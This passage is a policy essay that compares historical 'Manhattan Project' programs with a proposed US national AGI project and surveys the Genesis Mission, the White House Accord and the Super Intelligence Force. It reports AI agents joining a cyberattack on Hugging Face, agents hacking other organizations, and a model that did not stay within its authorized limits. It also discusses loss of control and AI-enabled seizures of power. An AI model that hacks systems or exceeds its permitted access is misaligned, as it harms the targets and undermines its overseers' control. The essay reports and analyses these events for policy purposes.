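The work nearly always went to an existing civilian agency or, as with the Department of Energy, to one that Congress assembled from existing offices. Pink Sheet's *AIDS Vaccine Research Center to Be Formed at NIH, Clinton Announces* reported that the center was to come from parts of two NIH institutes, without separate funds. Several departments shared Chertoff's initiative. GAO advised the White House budget office to define who did what. The office replied that it already had, and it took no further action.

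The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and Warp Speed were the real exceptions to the usual pattern. The Corporation was independent and lasted less than six years, while the National Cancer Institute, which Lasker had wanted to take out of NIH, still exists as part of it. One comparison doesn't establish a rule, but an agency with other work and old allies probably has a better chance of surviving after the emergency that enlarged it ends.

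Few people asked Congress to create a single authority with power over other laws, so the evidence that it also refused to do this is weaker than it looks. The only clear case is the Energy Mobilization Board, which Congress rejected. Lasker's proposed agency would have been independent of NIH but still subject to other laws.

ACT UP proposed an AIDS Cure Project that would have cost $1.84 billion over five years and had the power of "eminent domain" over treatments that companies were holding back, according to POZ (1995), a magazine for people with HIV. The resulting bill would have barred NIH staff from running the project. It gathered 25 cosponsors, all Democrats, and never got past a subcommittee, according to ProPublica's *H.R.761*. Turner and Michael blame the bill's failure on lobbyists for AIDS charities that feared for their own funding. A simpler explanation is that Republicans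 had just taken control of Congress.

Congress has sometimes made exceptions to the ordinary rules. It limited lawsuits against the Alaska pipeline, and Warp Speed could use the Defense Production Act. The 1993 AIDS law also took spending decisions away from NIH's institute directors, who fought it. That power was limited, but the House Appropriations Committee still voted to return the money to the institutes, according to Treatment Action Group's *House Republican Plan Calls for AIDS Research Dollars to Be Mixed*. Congress has made exceptions for named projects and for emergencies it had foreseen, but not for a body free to choose its own projects.

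### Missed dates and late benefits

Most of the stated dates passed without the intended result, including those for cancer (1976), energy independence (1980), synthetic fuels (1987), fusion (2000) and the AIDS vaccine (2007). Clinton's speech on the vaccine shows how such dates come about. He said there were "no guarantees", then a few sentences later called a vaccine "simply a question of when".

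SunShot is the clearest exception, since solar power reached the program's 2020 price target three years early. Operation Warp Speed produced a vaccine on time but delivered the doses late. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, based his target date on long experience, while Garb based one on an anniversary. Experts' dates can be unreliable too, since the National Ignition Facility was ten years late.

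The useful results often came long afterwards, and sometimes in another field. In 1995 and 1996 several laboratories discovered how HIV gets into cells, and a drug based on one of those discoveries reached patients in 2007. The vaccine center that Clinton announced never produced an AIDS vaccine, but Barney Graham was working there when he and Jason McLellan developed a method for locking proteins in shape. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine used that method 23 years after Clinton's announcement. The government paid for Moderna's vaccine through BARDA.

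These benefits are real, but almost any program that funds enough good scientists will produce something useful within 23 years. The mirror fusion machine at Livermore, for example, left behind some magnets. The sponsors would need to show that the by-products were worth more than anything else the money could have bought, and nobody has done that for any of these programs.

### Too little money, or the wrong kind of problem?

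When one of these programs falls short, its supporters tend to say the government never spent enough. Critics answer that money and management could not have solved the problem.

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar makes the critics' case in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. He argues that physicists had worked out the essential theory of the bomb by about the summer of 1942, and that most of the remaining work was engineering, above all separating uranium. Niels Bohr had thought this would require turning the whole United States into a factory. By contrast, scientists in the federal initiative to map the brain are still trying to find out how the brain works. Jogalekar thinks the initiative is more like the small-scale study of atoms in the 1930s.

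He understates how much the bomb's designers still had to discover. By his own account, nobody had any experience with implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, when they started working on it. They could take that risk partly because the uranium bomb didn't depend on implosion. So a crash program can cope with an unsolved problem or two if it has another way to reach its goal.

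The War on Cancer is the best evidence for Jogalekar's side, because it received most of the money sought but didn't produce the cures hoped for by 1976. But a few years is a short time for biological research, and we can't conclude from this case that the money was wasted.

Synthetic fuels fit neither explanation very well. The Great Plains plant worked, and more money would have bought more fuel that sold at a loss. The program needed expensive oil, so we can't infer from it how a similar one would do in a decade when oil stayed expensive. We can infer even less from Project Independence, because price controls worked against it.

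Fusion is supporters' best case because the planned money never came, but that also means it can't show whether the plan would have worked.

The clean energy calls led to too little research to test either view. The battery hub missed its target, but its spending was far below wartime levels. The fall in solar and battery prices supports the argument by Yang and Oppenheimer, and by Mowery and colleagues, that buyers are important, but it doesn't prove that a much larger research program would have failed.

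Warp Speed had nearly ready science, plenty of money and a guaranteed buyer, so it can't show which of them mattered most. An earlier program offers a little evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* explains that in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments for biological and other attacks. Although companies had a guaranteed buyer with money to spend, CIDRAP News' *Congress passes public health preparedness bill* (2006) described the program as "languishing" two years later. A buyer is not enough if companies can't afford to develop something to sell, so Congress created BARDA to support that expensive stage of development.

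AIDS allows the closest comparison because drug and vaccine research addressed the same disease, with the same funding agency, during the same period of rising budgets. Drug combinations that kept patients alive arrived in 1995 and 1996. In 2012, five years after Clinton's target date for a vaccine, Harrington still described one as elusive. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies were also investing and could expect to sell treatments for years. Still, a general shortage of money can't explain why researchers reached one goal and not the other.

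Fusion's missed date is the only one that a lack of money is enough to explain. The other programs either got much of their money and still missed, or were making something that too few people would buy at its cost. This supports the critics on deadlines, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the research was worth paying for.

### How much seven cases can prove

Every call in the table had the support of a president or a senior member of Congress, but most calls never get it. In 2013, Wellerstein was noticing new calls at a rate of about fifty a year. GOOD noted that after the 2008 election, members of Congress wanted a Manhattan Project for Detroit and doctors wanted one for health care. Calls like these seldom produce a law or an agency to study. The famous cases therefore make it look as if calls raise budgets more often than they do, and the most likely result of the next call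 is probably nothing.

Choosing cases by their slogan can create a different bias by leaving out successes. Warp Speed's planners dropped the Manhattan Project name before the program became public, so a stricter search for the phrase might have missed it. The table omits the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early, in 2003, even though people often compared it to the Manhattan Project. Including more such programs would make large, directed research look better.

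The small number of successes is a more serious problem. Of the six later programs, only Warp Speed succeeded, and adding Apollo makes two. Like the Manhattan Project, both had a clear goal, a government customer, enough money and science that was nearly ready. Since these conditions always appeared together, the record doesn't show which of them a program could do without. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible sets of answers, but the table has only seven rows. The table can rule out the idea that a crash program must escape oversight to succeed, because that takes only one counterexample, and both Apollo and Warp Speed had outsiders checking them.

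Hindsight also affects the answers. It is easy to write "mostly" under "science ready" for Warp Speed now that hundreds of millions of people have had the vaccines. If the vaccines had failed, people would routinely cite Deborah Birx's early objection to mRNA as proof that the science wasn't ready. The six questions have a similar weakness. They came largely from studying the Manhattan Project, so it was bound to do well on most of them. The questions would be a fairer test of a program if someone had written down the answers before it began.

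## Whether a national AGI project would meet the same conditions

The United States had no crash program to build AGI in October 2026, so anyone judging a proposal for one can still write down the answers to the six questions before it begins. A recommendation from a commission that advises Congress and an essay by a former OpenAI researcher have shaped most of the debate. The researcher thought the government would end up running AGI development whether or not anyone recommended it.

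### What the commission and Aschenbrenner wanted

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). It wanted the executive branch to have the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. According to the full text in *Laughable Madness*, an attack on the idea by the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson, the commission also wanted the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders.

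The commission named no sum, site or leader, and did not ask for secrecy. The tools it proposed are closer to Operation Warp Speed's than to the Manhattan Project's. The best argument for them is that purchase contracts and priority ratings both worked in 2020. But Warp Speed had given priority ratings to only 18 supply contracts by that December. A rating for the whole "AI ecosystem" could cover much of what the country's richest companies buy, and ordinary defense orders would have to wait behind those purchases.

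Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published his essay series *Situational Awareness* five months earlier. Its chapter *IV. The Project* is mostly a forecast. He predicted that between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred top researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He did not expect outright nationalization. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it had with uranium before 1942.

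Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is about theft. An AI system's weights are the numbers that store everything it has learned, so a spy who copies them has the finished product. No spy could have stolen the Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge this way. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can resist a determined Chinese intelligence service without the government's help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated already, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

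He also objects to leaving so much power with company heads. If superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, would be the most powerful weapon in the world, then letting a chief executive command it is the radical proposal. A single project with a clear lead could also pause for a few months when a safety test looked bad, whereas competing companies might not dare.

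Part of the forecast has come true. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change minds in Washington, and suggested it might be AI hacking critical systems on its own. According to an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. The companies have not merged, but the period he forecast runs until the end of 2028.

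### Progress without a theory

In 2019 Joseph Martin and Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the bomb's builders had needed very little new nuclear physics, while nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. Thórisson made the same objection in 2024 and compared an AGI project to a crash program for alchemy in the 1100s.

Engineers have since built much more capable systems without the missing theory. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. In May 2026 it put the equivalent figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its current tests can reliably measure. This progress undercuts the part of Thórisson's argument that cited GPT-4's failure at tic-tac-toe and predicted that a national project would produce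 only a disappointing continuation of the technology of the day.

A crash program can do without a theory if its managers have another reason to think that more effort will bring the goal closer. AI companies have one, because their systems have kept improving as they added computing power and refined their training methods. But they don't have a quantity to aim for. The British scientists of 1941 could estimate that a bomb needed about ten kilograms of purified uranium. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the computing power AGI needs, or be sure that present methods will lead to it. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original authors rejected both results. Stronger models have come out since, so these findings may understate what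 such systems can do now.

Controlling the product is the weaker part of the science. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can act outside the limits its owners set. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the risk of losing control of AI with the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Before that test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of ignition, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. AI researchers have no such calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems carry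 out AI research by themselves at full speed. Other experts disagree, which suggests that this science is much less settled than the physics of 1942 was.

Researchers mostly have the science they need to build more capable AI systems, but they lack the science to control them. A government that wants a usable weapon or a trustworthy adviser needs a system that is both capable and controllable.

### No agreed finish line

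The commission describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. Martin and Halina point out that everybody at the first atomic test knew the project had succeeded, whereas researchers cannot agree on how they would recognize AGI.

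Their point has held up well. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its newest test. The model got 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard testing software and 99.9 percent the same day with software that used features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said the model "saturates" the test, and the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. If a national project had been due to deliver AGI that month, its director and its critics could have used the foundation's figures to reach opposite conclusions about whether it had succeeded.

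Congress could choose a narrower goal. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders could check whether a goal like that had been met if someone wrote down in advance what the system had to do without help. Even then, it is unclear where the program would stop, whereas Groves had one thing to deliver, the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which he expects soon afterwards.

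Being first may also matter less than it did with the bomb. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell expect the advantage to go to the country that applies AI most effectively across its society. They propose an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo instead.

### Buyers who already exist

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation failed largely because nobody wanted its product at the price. AI companies, by contrast, have private buyers who are paying for much of the work, whatever the government does. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year.

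This makes the customer question easier for a program that lets the companies sell the technology, and much harder for one that does not. Aschenbrenner wants military uses to come first and civilian ones later, citing Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the same technology in the 707. But Boeing did not have to finance the bombers from airline sales. If the best AI systems stay inside a secure facility, the companies lose the revenue from selling them, and the government has to replace it.

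*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, raises the same problem from the public's side. It argues that competing companies have a strong reason to sell better systems to more people at lower prices. A single national project would have much less reason to do so, which would leave everyone outside it weaker.

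### Six times the bomb's share of the economy

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. Chessen and Martell put that share at $100 billion a year today, which is a little low. American GDP is now somewhat more than $31 trillion a year, and 0.4 percent of that is about $125 billion.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware.

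| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole Manhattan Project, in today's dollars | about $36 billion |
| 0.4% of today's GDP, for one year | about $125 billion |
| 0.4% of today's GDP, for four years | about $500 billion |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | about $725 billion |

The four companies planned to spend about 2.3 percent of GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. This somewhat overstates the AI effort, because the $725 billion includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad, and the companies duplicate one another's work. But if only about a sixth of the money went toward AGI, it would still match the Manhattan Project's peak share. In 2019 Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, probably one at war, could gather that kind of money for a single technical project, and they did not foresee how much private companies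 would spend.

Most people who called for earlier Manhattan Projects wanted Congress to supply money that nobody else would. AI companies have raised money without Congress, but that funding may not last. The historian Adam Tooze notes that the technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash but now depend on Wall Street and risky bonds (*AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project*, 2026, a *Financial Times* column published in Arabic by *Al Bayan*). If investors lose confidence, AI spending could fall as fast as spending on energy research did in the 1980s.

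Congress seems unlikely to replace that funding, since even Apollo took no larger a share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did. Aschenbrenner points out that in March 2020 Congress found more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. That shows Congress can act on that scale once, when frightened, but an AGI project would need large sums every year, probably just when it had taken the best products off the market.

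### Who has the people and the machines

Groves hired companies to build and run government-owned plants. Today the AI and cloud companies own the data centers, hold the chips and employ most of the leading researchers.

Tooze's main objection to the comparison is that the bomb project was the model of state industrial policy and opened an age of publicly funded science, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and businessmen with large conflicts of interest now direct it. He is right about the history, but it is a weaker guide to what happens next, because the government also took over uranium research that universities and private foundations had begun. However, that research was tiny in 1940, and moving it into the Army did not threaten anyone's fortune.

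A handful of people already have something like Groves's authority, each over one company. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares them with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A company head who releases a powerful model also decides alone, although the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She thinks the nuclear analogy is helpful as a warning against leaving so much to one person. It is less helpful for thinking about control, because no government had to worry about customers misusing an atomic bomb.

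Putting one official in charge would require Congress or the president to merge rival companies, set aside the antitrust laws, and persuade the staff to join. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring, and less freedom to leave. Many might refuse those conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a large share of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, whom such vetting would be most likely to exclude.

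### Checking a program that has to keep secrets

Aschenbrenner does not want to keep Congress uninformed again, and he says in a footnote that key officials should perhaps need Senate confirmation. He trusts the government's institutions because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for hundreds of years, while the special boards meant to restrain AI companies failed the first time anyone tested them.

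Another of his footnotes weakens this argument. He warns that a company head might be able to overthrow the government without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same could apply to a president or a project director, since generals can block an illegal order only if it can't be carried out without them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) count such a seizure of power among the main dangers of a race to superintelligence, since whoever controls a system that can defeat foreign armies can also defeat opponents at home.

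Forethought argues that when several companies work on AGI, each has experts who could notice if a rival's system was unsafe or secretly loyal to whoever trained it, and each has a reason to say so. In a single project, those experts would all work for the same employer. Congress could compensate with rules, such as limiting the project to training and safety-testing the basic models and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a powerful enough project could ignore such rules. Forethought's best guess is therefore that centralizing would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain and lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, only a single project might be able to protect its weights from theft.

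The FDA could refuse to authorize Warp Speed's vaccines. Neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner proposes an equivalent regulator for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven safety features for a project under the government's direct control, which reflects more thought about outside checks than anyone gave the Manhattan Project in 1942.

### What rivals would do

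Germany and Japan never tried to stop the Manhattan Project, because they did not know about it. An AGI project could not count on the same secrecy. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a former head of Google and a founder of the data company Scale AI. They reject the commission's idea because they expect China to retaliate. In their view, a state that fell behind would act early, because its survival would be threatened whether its rival gained overwhelming power or lost control of its AI. It might begin by having insiders tamper with the training data, then launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and fire missiles as a last resort. Burying the data centers to protect them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The paper calls this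 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that governments should maintain it deliberately.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's plan as a desert compound, visible to any satellite, that would aim for a global monopoly of power, but the commission proposed no compound. The description fits Aschenbrenner's proposal much better, since he signs off by telling his friends he will see them in the desert.

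The reasoning also has a gap, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If rivals attack whatever threatens them, they have had reason to attack those projects for some time. Perhaps a government's open bid for dominance would alarm China more than the same machines in private hands, but then part of the danger comes from announcing a Manhattan Project, and a quieter program of contracts might avoid it. The notes to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) record that other writers question whether the conditions for deterrence exist at all. The same work warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

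Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing fails on its own premises. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China has a strong reason to stop an American project by force. The United States could avoid that only by hiding the project, which seems impossible given how much electricity and equipment it would need, or by letting China believe it might win, which would mean a very close race with no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by spying.

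They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", which they illustrate with numbers. If both hold back, each gets 10. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 1. If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). With these payoffs, it should hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine.

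This result depends on the payoffs, though. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could use its head start to make the technology safe, so he in effect assumes a payoff of something like 12. Katzke and Futerman reply that war, loss of control and the end of democracy make winning worth far less than it seems. The earlier cases can't settle this disagreement, because none involved a rival with both the means and the motive to stop the work.

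### Whether sooner is better

A crash program makes sense only if reaching the goal sooner is better. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported. President Trump answered that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

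Tooze notes that many people immediately suspected the company heads of spreading fear to get rules that would protect their position. They do have that interest, but OpenAI also gave up a planned release, which is an expensive way to influence regulation, so the suspicion probably doesn't explain everything. As for governments, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Edward Roussel, Lode Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

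Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without a way to verify a treaty each side would suspect the other of cheating. A subtler argument for speed is that a country with a long lead could slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken. Forethought accepts this reasoning but doubts that a pause would be politically feasible, because a government that has presented its program as a race against China would find it hard to explain one.

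A national project would also change who could call for a pause. Amodei and Altman can pause because they run the companies. Martin and Halina recall that the Chicago scientists who questioned the use of the bomb correctly predicted an arms race, but that it made no difference. Researchers who moved to a secure government site would probably have about as little say.

### A funding program or real control

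If Congress or a president adopts the slogan for AGI, the record suggests that an ordinary funding program will follow. The earlier calls nearly always ended with more money for existing agencies, working under ordinary rules, and Congress refused to create the Energy Mobilization Board. The commission's proposal already resembles an ordinary funding program. Officials also use the slogan already, but without the Manhattan Project's central control. Gibbons recalls that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the White House has linked its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project.

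An ordinary program would matter less for AGI than it did for cancer. The War on Cancer's money transformed the budget of the main agency in the field, but an extra $10 billion a year for AGI would equal 1.4 percent of what four companies planned to invest in 2026. The government could contribute more by providing things the companies can't buy, such as the intelligence agencies' help against spies, and it wouldn't need a Manhattan Project to do that.

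AGI differs from the earlier goals in ways that could make real government control more likely. Energy came from thousands of companies and cancer research from hundreds of laboratories, but a few companies hold most of what an AGI project would need, so a government could take charge of them fairly quickly. The military stakes are also closer to those of 1942 than to those of any later call. The US government has moved fast when it was frightened and wanted the product itself, most recently with Operation Warp Speed. A stolen model or a devastating cyberattack might prompt it to move that fast on AGI.

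Warp Speed left the drug companies independent, and Forethought points out that a government can be heavily involved through contracts without merging companies. Rising costs don't have to reduce the field to one project either, because there is room for a second company if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. Contracts with several competing companies therefore look much more likely than a single project under a director like Groves, though a war or a disaster would change those odds considerably.

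Central control of an AGI project would also be harder to undo than in earlier projects. The Army handed its atomic plants to a civilian commission in 1947, and Warp Speed's organization closed after about a year and a half. Superintelligence might give the people in charge the means to stay in power, which neither the bomb nor the vaccines did. Congress would therefore have to decide who can restrain the project before it succeeds.

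## What the US government has set up for AI so far

The US government has one AI program, the Genesis Mission, that the president has compared to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI to speed up scientific research and does not set out to build AGI. President Trump started it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it, he called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo program as the inspiration instead.

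In the autumn of 2026 Trump also signed a voluntary agreement with six of the companies that build the most capable AI. He set up a task force concerned with such companies under the director of national intelligence.

### Inventories, plans and a platform

Trump told the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment into one system, called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models on scientific data, and AI agents would help them test hypotheses and run automated experiments. The order sets these deadlines:

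| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges of national importance |
| February 2026 | Find out what computing power is available |
| March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and AI models, and plan how to add more |
| July 2026 | Review which laboratories could run experiments directed by AI |
| August 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
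| November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Most of this is planning. In February the department published 26 challenges, from fusion power to the supply of critical minerals, and by the mission's first anniversary it had unveiled the platform.

One of the Genesis Mission's aims is better AI, because Trump also wanted faster "AI development". But the mission's director, Darío Gil, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI: "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering." None of the tasks in the order is to build AGI.

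Gil is the Energy Department's under secretary for science. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that he shares leadership of the mission with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who coordinates the other agencies. The order gives Kratsios "general leadership" and makes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission within the Energy Department.

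The order provided no money, because only Congress can do that. Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", as presidents usually do. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) adds that an executive order can't create new legal powers either. Sokhansanj and Arnold regard other agencies' cooperation as more of an aspiration, because Trump directed only the Energy Department to take specific actions.

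A House Republican introduced a bill in December 2025 to give the order the force of law. It had two cosponsors, both Republicans, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). BillTrack50's *US HR6360* (2025) still listed it as in committee in March 2026.

### Where the $5 billion comes from

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, EIN Presswire, 2026). The Energy Department named its first 278 projects the same day. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the $5 billion was funding these projects, which the department had chosen from more than 5,000 applications.

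The projects came from a separate call for applications worth $293 million, which would average about $1 million per project. The largest will get $60 million over three years to help deliver nuclear plants faster. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The notice also states that selection does not commit the department to paying.

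A full breakdown of the $5 billion into new and existing money does not seem to be public. The table lists the larger sums that officials or reporters have described, some of which may overlap. The Defense Department and National Science Foundation (NSF) figures come from FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

| Source | Amount | What kind of money |
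|---|---|---|
| Budget law of 2025 | $150 million | Appropriated for AI models at the Energy Department before the mission existed |
| Energy Department's call for projects | $293 million | Offered for research awards |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2026 | Over $200 million | From the current year's budget |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Planned for a budget that Congress had not passed |
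| NSF, 20 test beds | Over $400 million | Announced investment |
| NSF, datasets | $100 million | Announced investment |
| Industry partners | $2.5 billion | Computing power, access to AI models and other help |

The Defense Department and NSF items come to about $2 billion. If the Defense Department's plans for 2027 count toward the $5 billion, Congress had not yet appropriated about a quarter of it. The agencies also promised datasets and research facilities they already had.

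The $150 million is the clearest case of Congress providing new money for this kind of work. It came from the July 2025 law that also took back unspent clean energy funds. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that it pays for "self-improving" AI models for uses such as chip design and new energy technology. That phrase could describe a step toward AGI, but $150 million would not pay for much. Even the full $5 billion is less than 1 percent of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

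### What Congress did with the request

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls this "new funding" for the Genesis Mission and several AI supercomputers, but the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes it as money moved from the department's Office of Science.

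Both descriptions are accurate, but the committee's is more useful. The AI office had no budget the year before, so its money was new. The request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, however, so the total for all the department's science offices would have risen by only $116 million, or 1.4 percent. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The War on Cancer also grew partly at the expense of other research, but in that case Congress provided much more money overall.

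The House bill gave the new AI office no money and raised the Office of Science's budget by $275 million. Legis1 reports that the House committee also declined to move $4.7 billion of old infrastructure money into a new fund for power plants and into AI and quantum research. Yet FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the committee's chairman, Tom Cole, said the bill supported the Genesis Mission. He may have meant that existing offices could pay for it, since the bill raises spending on the department's computing research.

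In November the Senate's appropriators also turned down the $1.2 billion for the office. Their draft would let three existing offices spend up to about $468 million on the mission. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and a stopgap law was keeping the department's spending at the previous year's level until December 11. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that "we are limited by funding". He said the mission would take a decade and could not succeed on the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own".

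In October the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One project will help Commonwealth Fusion Systems build a computer model of its fusion machine.

### The White House Accord

The Genesis Mission gives the government no control over the companies that might build AGI. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies met at the White House to sign a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The meeting followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other organizations. The signers came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did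 not sign, although both companies are among the largest investors in AI data centers.

The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. It should have an internal team to check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor to check it again, and an independent committee of its board to receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. As reported, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government what its auditor found.

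Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signers say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the government writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The signers use the firmer "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to set standards.

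This is a fair reading, although the meetings could matter. The text leaves open whether the standards will later become law, and laws are easier to write around practices that companies already follow. For now, the accord gives no regulator the power to block a release, whereas the FDA could have blocked Warp Speed's vaccines.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator who became director of national intelligence in August. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

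The Force has a narrower job than its name suggests. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, so the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents involving AI, and at how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Gil and Kratsios, who run the main AI research program, were not among the leaders Trump named to review AI policy.

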